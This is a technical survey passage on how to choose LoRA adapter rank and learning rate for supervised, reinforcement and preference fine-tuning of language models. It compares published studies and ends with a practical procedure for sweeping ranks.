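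In a fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best learning rate for adapters was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Among the adapters, the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, and rank 1 needed a somewhat lower rate. Thinking Machines have no theory that explains the roughly tenfold ratio. Treating a full-rank adapter as equivalent to full fine-tuning predicts a ratio of the model's width divided by 2α, or 64 for Llama-3.1-8B at their setting of α = 32.

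Other groups have found much the same pattern on smaller tasks. In experiments from mlsquare's public code repository *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, Qwen3-4B adapters trained on 6,400 supervised examples matched full fine-tuning, again at about ten times the learning rate, though lower ranks needed lower rates. The AI hosting company Baseten (2025) trained adapters to write clinical notes of about 1,000 tokens. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up.

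The rank a task needs depends on more than data volume. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues trained adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on instruction examples for code and mathematics. On code, higher ranks always did better, and only rank 256 matched full fine-tuning (0.498 against 0.497). On mathematics, the lower ranks came much closer to full fine-tuning, perhaps because English word problems resemble the pretraining data more than code does. In continued pretraining on code, no adapter matched full fine-tuning. The best one scored 0.224 on the code benchmark HumanEval after 20 billion tokens, about what full fine-tuning had reached after 4 billion.

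*A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) reports a similar contrast outside alignment, though without a full fine-tuning run. Accuracy at judging how two sentences relate rose from 60.4% at rank 1 to 66.9% at rank 512 and was still rising. Accuracy on an image-classification task rose only from 72.4% to 73.1%, even though the training loss halved.

### Adapter placement and batch size

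Two adapters of the same rank can differ greatly in size, depending on which matrices they are applied to. The table gives Thinking Machines' parameter counts for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Matrices with adapters | Adapter rank | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 256 | 0.70 billion |
| MLP only | 256 | 0.49 billion |
| Attention only | 256 | 0.25 billion |
| MLP only | 128 | 0.24 billion |

Attention-only adapters of rank 256 learned less than MLP-only adapters of rank 128, although the two have nearly the same number of trainable parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters did not improve learning. Thinking Machines found the same ordering on a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, where each expert had its own adapter with an eighth of the total rank because eight experts process each token. The ordering also held for reinforcement learning on mathematics. By contrast, an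 earlier study of quantized adapters, QLoRA, found that adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters helped.

Thinking Machines conjecture a possible explanation based on how training on one example changes the model's output on another. For small changes, the effect depends on the dot product of the two examples' gradients, summed over all the weights the optimizer may change. Attention-only training leaves out the MLP's share of that sum, which is probably most of it, since the MLP holds about 80% of the weights in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

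Adapters also did worse than full fine-tuning at large batch sizes. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap in loss grew with batch size and was the same at every rank. At a batch size of 32, the gap was smaller and shrank during training. The researchers suspect that the adapter's product form, BA, causes the gap. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, then the gradient for B is proportional to GAᵀ and the gradient for A is proportional to BᵀG, so each factor's update depends on the other's current value. Both methods reached their best loss at small batch sizes, so a developer can mostly avoid the gap. But a researcher who sees an adapter fall short at a large batch size could easily attribute the gap to its rank.

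### Rank 1 in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines had the model write several answers to each mathematics problem and rewarded the correct ones. Each answer's advantage was its reward minus the average reward for that problem, and the algorithm made answers with a positive advantage more likely. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B for GSM8K and the harder MATH problems because Qwen models had already been trained to do mathematics in pretraining.

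At their best learning rates, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. Larger experiments trained the base Qwen3-8B model on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 problems, with answers capped at 8,192 tokens. Accuracy rose almost identically at every rank and under full fine-tuning, both in training and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The models' answers also grew longer in the same way, with more backtracking and checking.

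Hugging Face repeated the rank-1 result in the documentation of TRL, its training library. It trained SmolLM3-3B for 500 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for the adapter and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning, and the average reward curves matched. The test used one rank and one learning rate per method and measured only training reward, so it supports the claim that rank 1 can match full fine-tuning but gives no evidence about accuracy on new problems.

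### The capacity argument

Thinking Machines expected this result because of an estimate of how much information reinforcement learning puts into a model.

1. In supervised training, every token of the answer is something to learn. The loss is typically around one bit per token, so an answer of a thousand tokens contains up to about a thousand bits.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answer itself, and the only new information is the reward. For a right-or-wrong reward, that is at most one bit per answer.
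3. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which makes 320,000 answers and at most 320,000 bits.
4. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has almost 3 million trainable numbers, nearly ten times as many.

A rank-1 adapter therefore has more than enough capacity. By the same count of at most one bit per answer, DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most about 5.3 million bits from the 5.3 million answers it learned from. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce this training, but did not test it.

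The one-bit figure can be stated more exactly. The gradient from one answer is S × A, where S is the gradient of the answer's log probability and A is its advantage. Given the current model, S does not depend on the reward function, so the gradient carries information about the reward only through A. That information is at most the entropy of A, which is at most log₂B bits if A can take B distinguishable values.

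This bound depends on the reward. A right-or-wrong reward supplies only about 0.47 bits per answer if the model solves 10% of its problems, and no information if it solves none. The reward model in RLHF gives a graded score, which could supply up to 8 bits per answer if it distinguishes 256 levels. A run of 320,000 answers could supply up to 2.6 million bits, about one for each number in a rank-1 adapter. The actual information is probably much lower, because similar answers get similar scores, but the adapter's capacity is no longer guaranteed to exceed it by the wide margin found in mathematics training. Thinking Machines caution that the claim may hold only for policy-gradient algorithms, which learn from a single reward per answer.

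The argument also moves from bits to rank, but a count of bits does not determine the rank of an update. An adapter must have room for the information, and some update of its rank must also produce the behavior. The bound does not address the second condition, so the argument explains why rank 1 could be enough for the MATH run, but the evidence that it was enough comes from the experiments.

For supervised training, counting bits gives a rough size for the adapter. Thinking Machines cite research in which networks stored about two bits per parameter after long training. At that rate, on a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-4 adapter could store about 22 million bits and a rank-8 adapter 44 million. Baseten's clinical notes contained about 30 million answer tokens, or 30 million bits at one bit per token. That falls between the two capacities, and Baseten's adapters stopped falling behind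 at a rank between 4 and 8. The close match is probably partly luck, because one bit per token is the estimate for memorizing a dataset, and learning its general pattern should take less.

#### Denser rewards

If capacity determines the rank needed, rewards that supply more information per answer should require higher ranks. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford course project, tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with three kinds of reward. One scored each finished answer, another each reasoning step, and the third every token, by comparing the model with a larger teacher. The table gives average accuracy over three seeds. The untrained model scored 37.5%.

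| Adapter rank | Reward per answer | Reward per step (peak) | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| 16 | 52.7% | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| 64 | 53.7% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3% | 48.3% | 42.0% |

Accuracy did not rise with rank for any reward. Gernitis concludes that the capacity hypothesis is false, but the runs were probably too short to test it. Each run used 16 answers per step for 100 steps, or 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens, which is at most 2.5 million bits even at one bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 1.1 million numbers and could store about 2.2 million bits. Even the densest reward could barely fill the smallest adapter, so the capacity argument also predicts no effect of rank in this experiment. With the per-step reward, models learned to write ever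 more steps without giving an answer, and accuracy fell to zero at every rank and under full fine-tuning.

*SRPO* (2026), which also trains with token-level feedback, proposes the opposite, that denser feedback suits low-rank updates because each example has a richer gradient. As evidence, it reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the full fine-tuning score on AIME 2024. Full fine-tuning scored 73.3%, so the gap is about half a problem out of 30. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), a mix of answer-level reward and token-level teaching gave average rewards between 0.824 and 0.844 at ranks 8 to 128. However, the runs lasted only 100 steps and had no full fine-tuning baseline.

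### Learning from 13 numbers

An ordinary adapter can't have fewer than millions of trainable numbers on a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below this with a method they call TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V hold the r strongest singular directions and values of the pretrained matrix W. The P's are fixed random r × r matrices, and training changes only the u numbers v₁ to v_u. Different weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter. The best results came from r = 2, where each matrix's update had a rank of at most 2 and used only the two strongest pretrained directions. *The Path Not Taken* argues that RL avoids those directions, but RL can evidently use them when updates are restricted to them.

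The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5 models trained with GRPO and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. The share of the gain from full fine-tuning is calculated from those averages.

| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Gain kept | Qwen2.5-7B-Math | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | – | 37.2 | – |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% | not given | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% | 43.7 | 29% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% | 52.8 | 70% |
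| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% | 55.0 | 80% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% | 59.5 | 100% |

The mathematics model gained more from full fine-tuning, and the small updates recovered less of that gain. This resembles the truncation results for RL, where the model that improved most also needed by far the highest rank. The table's first and last rows come from an earlier study by another group, so the runs are not fully matched.

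Morris and colleagues also report that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the performance of RL. On GSM8K, the 7B instruct model scored 91% after RL on 13 parameters and 95% after RL on 120, while supervised training with the same numbers of parameters reached 83% and 84%. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. If the higher figure is correct, RL on 13 parameters added about three points, and the small supervised updates lowered the score.

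The comparison also changes both the training method and the source of the text. Supervised training used the dataset's written solutions, while RL used the model's own answers. Morris and colleagues note that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that such training left about as many weights unchanged as RL did. Some of the 100- to 1,000-fold difference may therefore come from the source of the text.

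Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models of similar size, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. The researchers suggest that the models already had the necessary knowledge and mainly learned a style, such as writing longer answers. They tested only mathematics and make no claim about other domains.

### Tina

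In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained adapters with GRPO on the 1.5B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their rank sweep used 1,390 training problems. The average score over six benchmarks was 47.7 at rank 4, 47.9 at rank 8, 48.9 at rank 16, 48.5 at rank 32 and 47.0 at rank 64, compared with 41.2 before GRPO training. Accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 ranged from 20.0% to 46.7% across these runs with no pattern by rank, so the small differences in the averages mean little.

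The sweep does not include a full fine-tuning run. For the main models, Wang and colleagues compared their adapters with models that other groups had trained in full on the same datasets. Their adapters averaged 48.4 against 48.7 for DeepScaleR, and 50.6 against 41.6 for Open-RS2. But they report the best checkpoint of each adapter run, chosen by its benchmark scores, which favors the adapters. The results support the claim that small adapters can produce a large gain in reasoning, but they don't show that adapters beat full fine-tuning.

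### Rank and distance from the starting model

Models trained at different ranks may differ even when their accuracy is the same. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, measured the KL divergence between each trained model and its starting point, which is a measure of how far the model's output probabilities had moved. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion weights on GSM8K for 300 steps, at ranks from 4 to 128. Divergence rose with rank in all three families, and at rank 64 and above it was about ten times as high as at rank 16 and below.

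They describe accuracy as stable across ranks, which is mostly true. For Gemma without the usual penalty on divergence, though, GSM8K accuracy rose with every increase in rank, from 48.2% to 52.3%. With the penalty, it fell to 46.4% at rank 128. Each setting used one seed, so the trend may be due to chance.

Rottman and colleagues support the result by proving, for a single-layer network, an upper bound on the divergence that grows with the square root of the rank. The square root comes from a loose step in the proof.

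1. They need to limit how far a rank-r matrix M can move an output vector, and use ‖Mx‖ ≤ ‖M‖_F‖x‖, where ‖M‖_F is the Frobenius norm.
2. For a matrix of rank r, ‖M‖_F is at most √r times the largest singular value σ₁, which gives ‖Mx‖ ≤ √r σ₁‖x‖.
3. But ‖Mx‖ ≤ σ₁‖x‖ already holds for any matrix, with no factor of √r.

The factor of √r is therefore not a reason to expect more divergence at higher ranks. A simpler possible explanation is the scaling constant α, which the paper does not report. If α grew with the rank, as it does in some common setups, higher-rank adapters took larger steps from the start.

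Rottman and colleagues compared rank-16 adapters with full fine-tuning on Gemma-3-1B. Without the divergence penalty, the reward under full fine-tuning fell to zero, while the adapter's reward stayed just below 4.0 with or without the penalty. They conclude that low rank itself keeps training stable. However, the collapse may be due to their fixed learning rate of 0.000005. Thinking Machines found that full fine-tuning needs about a tenth of an adapter's rate, and other researchers saw full GRPO training become unstable above roughly 0.000005.

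### Preference training

A limited search found no study that trained models with DPO, KTO or reward-model RLHF at several adapter ranks and with full fine-tuning, using the same data and tuned learning rates. The closest studies each lack part of that design.

The largest set of DPO runs is in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026). It covers four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, NeMo 12B and Phi 4), trained for safety, helpfulness, both together, or one after the other. The researchers ran every setting at ranks 16 and 64, with three seeds, and the results were roughly the same at both ranks. They did not have enough memory for a full-rank comparison, so they relied on evidence from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* that rank 64 is nearly indistinguishable from full fine-tuning. However, that work has no experiments on preference data.

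*LoRTA* (2024), which introduces a more compact variant of LoRA, includes a DPO sweep on Llama-2-7B. Results fluctuated across ranks and did not improve at larger ones, although rank did matter for instruction tuning in the same study. The rank-1 LoRA adapter had about 524,000 parameters, which is consistent with adapters on two attention matrices per layer. Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters learn less than MLP adapters of comparable size, so this sweep may have varied rank where adapters are less useful. The DPO comparison did not include full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues found that safety adapters trained with supervised fine-tuning were similarly insensitive to rank.

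For RLHF with a reward model, the best evidence covers one rank. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) ran PPO with rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices of LLaMA 7B, starting from a supervised model. Other language models, standing in for human raters, compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an OpenAI model. The supervised model won 37.0% of comparisons, the adapter-trained model 47.5%, and a released model trained by PPO with full fine-tuning 46.7%.

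Sun and colleagues had two GPUs and full fine-tuning needed eight, so they compared their adapters with a released model. That model had trained for the equivalent of 40 of their steps, against 100 for the adapters, so the runs were not matched. Setting the scaling constant α to 1 instead of 64 lowered the win rate by about six points, which was more than the gap between the methods. Removing the divergence penalty did no harm, which agrees with Rottman and colleagues, and the adapters largely avoided the loss of factual accuracy that PPO usually caused.

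Results from mathematics may not carry over to preference training. A right-or-wrong check on a mathematics answer is hard to fool, so a high-rank adapter can move the model far from its starting point with little harm. A reward model only estimates what people like, and a model that moves far enough can find answers that score well without being good. If divergence from the starting model grows with rank, the rank that earns the most reward may not produce the answers people prefer, so a sweep would have to measure both reward and human preference.

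DPO does not fit the capacity argument well either. Each label supplies at most one bit, so the labels for the 65,600 pairs in the largest safety run of Perin and colleagues supply at most 65,600 bits, about a fortieth of the number of parameters in a rank-1 adapter for the same model. But the preferred and rejected answers usually come from other models or people, and the gradient pushes the model toward one answer and away from the other token by token. In Altaf's control with half the labels swapped, the update was as large as in the real run, so much of what a DPO adapter has to store may come from the text of the answers.

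## Choosing an adapter rank from a measured update

A developer who already has a fully fine-tuned model might hope to skip the rank sweep by measuring the update's rank and giving the adapter the same rank. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) is the usual reason to expect that rank to be large. It gives the usual adapter rank as 8 to 64 and reports that holding 90% of a full update's energy took 10 to 100 times as many directions. Biderman and colleagues suggested that this might explain some of the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning in their tests.

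Choosing a rank by the 90% energy rank would nearly always rule out using an adapter. The update to one 4096 × 4096 query matrix in that study needed about 2,000 directions, nearly as many as noise would. A rank-2,000 adapter for that matrix has 2,000 × 8,192 = 16.4 million trainable numbers, almost as many as the 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The result would be the same for an update that contains nothing useful. In Altaf's DPO runs, the 90% energy rank was 53.6% of the maximum for the update from real preferences and 53.7% for the update from half-swapped labels, which taught no preference.

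Adapters often match full fine-tuning at far lower ranks, as the sweeps showed. When Biderman and colleagues trained on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad instruction dataset, even their lower-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning on conversation, school mathematics and general knowledge. For specialized code instructions, they needed rank 256.

They also cautioned that full fine-tuning may find high-rank solutions even when low-rank ones exist, and that reconstructing a weight matrix may take more directions than performing the task. Their measured updates came only from continued pretraining on code, and they thought instruction tuning might produce lower ranks. But Altaf's updates from instruction tuning two small models also needed roughly half of the available directions.

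The rank of a full fine-tuning update can be a poor guide to the adapter rank a task needs. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by training RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning reached 87.5% accuracy with updates whose eRank was above 400, in a model whose vectors have 768 entries. A rank-1 adapter reached 86.8%. Across six classification tasks, the rank-1 adapter was within 1.1 points of full fine-tuning on five and 3.1 points behind on the sixth. These tasks are much easier than turning a base model into an assistant.

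### Different updates with the same behavior

An update affects the model only through the inputs that its matrix receives, so many different updates can have the same effect.

1. Let the columns of X be the input vectors that a layer receives. The update changes the layer's outputs by ΔWX.
2. Suppose these vectors all lie in a k-dimensional space, and let P be the projection onto it. Then PX = X, so the update ΔWP changes the outputs in exactly the same way as ΔW.
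3. The rank of ΔWP is at most k, even if ΔW has full rank.

Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, though they don't lie exactly in a small subspace. The part of an update that acts on rarely used directions may matter little.

Adam can put energy into directions orthogonal to every input. Suppose every input to a layer is a multiple of (1, 2). Each row of the gradient is then also a multiple of (1, 2). Adam's first step keeps little more than the signs of the gradient's entries, so its rows are multiples of (1, 1). A tenth of that step's energy lies along (2, −1), which is orthogonal to every input. This energy has no effect on the model's behavior, but every measure of the update includes it.

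Part of the long tail may therefore be useless, but the tail's share of the energy doesn't show how much. In the truncation tests, removing the last 1.1% of an update's energy had no measurable effect on school mathematics, but WizardMath needed hundreds of directions to keep its gains.

A high rank also doesn't imply that training adjusted many numbers. Gurung and Campbell (2025), in *HYPERADAPT*, multiply each row i of a pretrained matrix by a trainable number aᵢ and each column j by a trainable number bⱼ. The update is

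ΔWᵢⱼ = (aᵢbⱼ − 1)Wᵢⱼ.

The method's update equals the rescaled matrix minus the original matrix W, so its rank can be up to twice that of W, limited by the size of the matrix. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the method trains only 8,192 numbers, the same as a rank-1 adapter, but its update can have full rank. On eight language-understanding tasks with RoBERTa-Large, the method averaged 86.9, compared with 85.0 for a rank-1 adapter, 87.8 for a standard adapter with eight times as many trainable numbers, and 88.9 for full fine-tuning. The experiment adapted only the query and value matrices, which are 1024 × 1024 in that model. For each of these matrices, an ordinary full-rank adapter would have about 1,000 times as many trainable numbers as this method.

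### New directions in adapter-trained weights

Adapters and full fine-tuning reach similar accuracy but change the weights differently. Shuttleworth and colleagues took the SVD of each full weight matrix before and after training and compared the ten strongest output directions after training with all the pretrained ones. They call a new direction an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity to every pretrained direction is below a chosen threshold. A direction can meet this definition even when the pretrained directions span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector can have a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each of 4,096 perpendicular directions.

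In RoBERTa classifiers and Llama models tuned on instructions, code or mathematics, full fine-tuning almost never produced intruder dimensions among the top ten directions. In the Llama-2-7B models, adapters produced them at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none.

The concentration of adapter updates helps explain the difference. If an update with Frobenius norm F lies in a single direction, that direction has a singular value of F. If 400 directions share the update equally, each has a singular value of F/20. A concentrated update is therefore much more likely to contain a direction whose singular value is comparable to the largest in the pretrained weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues illustrate this with a random rank-one matrix whose singular value is larger than any in the pretrained weights. Adding it to the weights should produce an intruder dimension.

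Intruder dimensions matter for choosing a rank because they seem to damage other abilities. In rank-8 adapters trained at several learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions correlated closely with the loss on pretraining text (a rank correlation of 0.97), but not significantly with accuracy on the task. Shuttleworth and colleagues then weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix. For a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting (the rise in loss on pretraining text) and lowered mathematics accuracy by 0.1%. At rank 16, the same reduction removed 47% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%. The learned skill apparently depends more on intruder dimensions in a small adapter.

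Weakening a neighboring pretrained direction increased forgetting, so the choice of direction matters. A stricter control would shrink the whole adapter uniformly. In Altaf's re-test of *Timber*, uniform shrinking did better than the spectral edits on school mathematics but worse than Timber's own edit on graduate-level science questions.

Developers who train in several stages should be especially careful. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence and merged each adapter into the weights before the next task, the model lost more of its earlier skills at every adapter rank than with full fine-tuning, and it lost the most at low ranks. Alignment training also proceeds in stages, but the researchers did not test SFT followed by DPO.

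### Unused rank in a trained adapter

After training an adapter, a developer can use the singular values of its update BA to check how evenly it uses its directions, without decomposing BA itself. QR decomposition writes B as Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ as Q₂R₂, where the Q's have perpendicular unit columns and the R's are r × r. The singular values of BA are then those of R₁R₂ᵀ, which is only 16 × 16 for a rank-16 adapter.

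A chess experiment shows how concentrated adapter changes can be. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained an adapter for Qwen3-14B so that the model reasoned partly in hidden vectors instead of words, then ran 150 steps of GRPO with a reward that required legal moves. The share of legal moves on 100 test positions rose from 48% to 61%, but the model's play did not get stronger.

Kshirsagar subtracted the adapter's contribution before RL from its contribution afterward in all 280 matrices. The differences had an average participation ratio of 2.5 out of a possible 32. The maximum is 32 because the difference between two rank-16 updates can have rank 32. The average describes only the change during RL, so an adapter that had used all 16 directions before RL could still have changed along only two or three directions.

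A participation ratio of 2.5 also doesn't mean that three directions are enough. Because the participation ratio lies between the stable rank and its square, the strongest direction in such a matrix holds between 40% and 63% of the energy, and dozens of weaker directions could share the rest. Kshirsagar proposed testing the strongest directions by adding them to the pre-RL model, but had not yet done so. The results come from one training run. They fit the evidence that rank-1 adapters can be enough for RL, but don't show that rank 1 would have been enough here.

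The same experiment gives some evidence that different updates can produce similar behavior. A second GRPO run used the same reward but started from a different checkpoint, and its model reasoned in words. Both runs eliminated false claims of checkmate on the test positions, yet the cosine similarity between their weight changes was only 0.034.

Trained adapters may also use less than their full rank because of how developers scale them. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-768 adapters with two settings of the scaling constant α. With α = 2r, the effective rank (eRank) of the updates was above 100. With α = 8, which makes the adapter's multiplier α/r 192 times smaller, it was below 50. (Another appendix gives the first figure as above 768, which is impossible for a rank-768 update.) A low effective rank can therefore reflect the training settings as much as the task.

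Awofeso and colleagues found that the stable rank of adapter updates stays in a narrow range as the adapter rank rises. They retuned the learning rate for each rank but kept other standard settings from the original LoRA work. If these included a fixed α, LoRA's α/r scaling may explain part of the plateau. They also found that accuracy fell once the stable rank of the combined weights, W + ΔW, moved too far from that of the base model. The threshold differed between tasks and models, so it isn't a general rule for choosing rank.

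### A procedure for choosing the rank

A developer can start by estimating how much information the training data contains. For example, 20,000 answers of 500 tokens contain about 10 million bits, at one bit per token. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B can store roughly 5.5 million bits, at two bits per trainable number, so a sweep could start around rank 2. This estimate is rough and can be far off. In Prasad and colleagues' Gemma experiment, example answers that gave only the result had the fewest tokens to learn, but matching the target accuracy with them took thousands of times as many trainable numbers as with short programs.

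The next step is to train adapters at widely spaced ranks, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, with several learning rates for each. Four learning rates per rank make 20 runs, which can be compared with four full fine-tuning runs at about a tenth of those learning rates. Training on a small part of the data would save time but could make a low rank look adequate, because low-rank adapters often keep up at first and fall behind later.

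The rule for setting α should stay the same throughout the sweep. Biderman and colleagues recommend α = 2r. When they trained a rank-256 adapter on code, α = 512 did better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried. The rule isn't essential in every setting, since Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning at high ranks with α fixed at 32.

The best learning rate for the task may be too high to preserve the model's other abilities. Biderman and colleagues advise using the highest rate that trains stably, within a range from 0.00001 to 0.0005. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments, higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting even when task accuracy was similar. Two ranks can therefore perform equally well on the target task but differ in how much they harm other abilities, and at a high enough learning rate an adapter can cause more forgetting than full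 fine-tuning.

Each run needs a measurement of loss and tests of both the target behavior and abilities that should not change. After four passes over code instructions, Biderman and colleagues' rank-16 adapter scored 0.358 on HumanEval, far below the best full fine-tuning score of 0.497, although low ranks were enough for the chat mixture. An assistant that must do both needs the rank that the harder task requires. But a higher rank does not always preserve other abilities better. On three unrelated reasoning tests, their fully fine-tuned code model averaged 0.414 and the rank-64 adapter 0.509. On small benchmarks, chance can easily reverse the order of similar ranks, and picking the best of 20 runs favors lucky ones. Repeating the leading candidates with new seeds and scoring them on a separate test set reduces both problems.

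Finally, the developer can inspect the chosen adapter's spectrum and truncate the adapter to several smaller ranks. The result only suggests which ranks to try, because the recovery rank can be higher or lower than the rank that training needs. The developer still has to train the smaller adapter, with its own learning rate, before relying on it.
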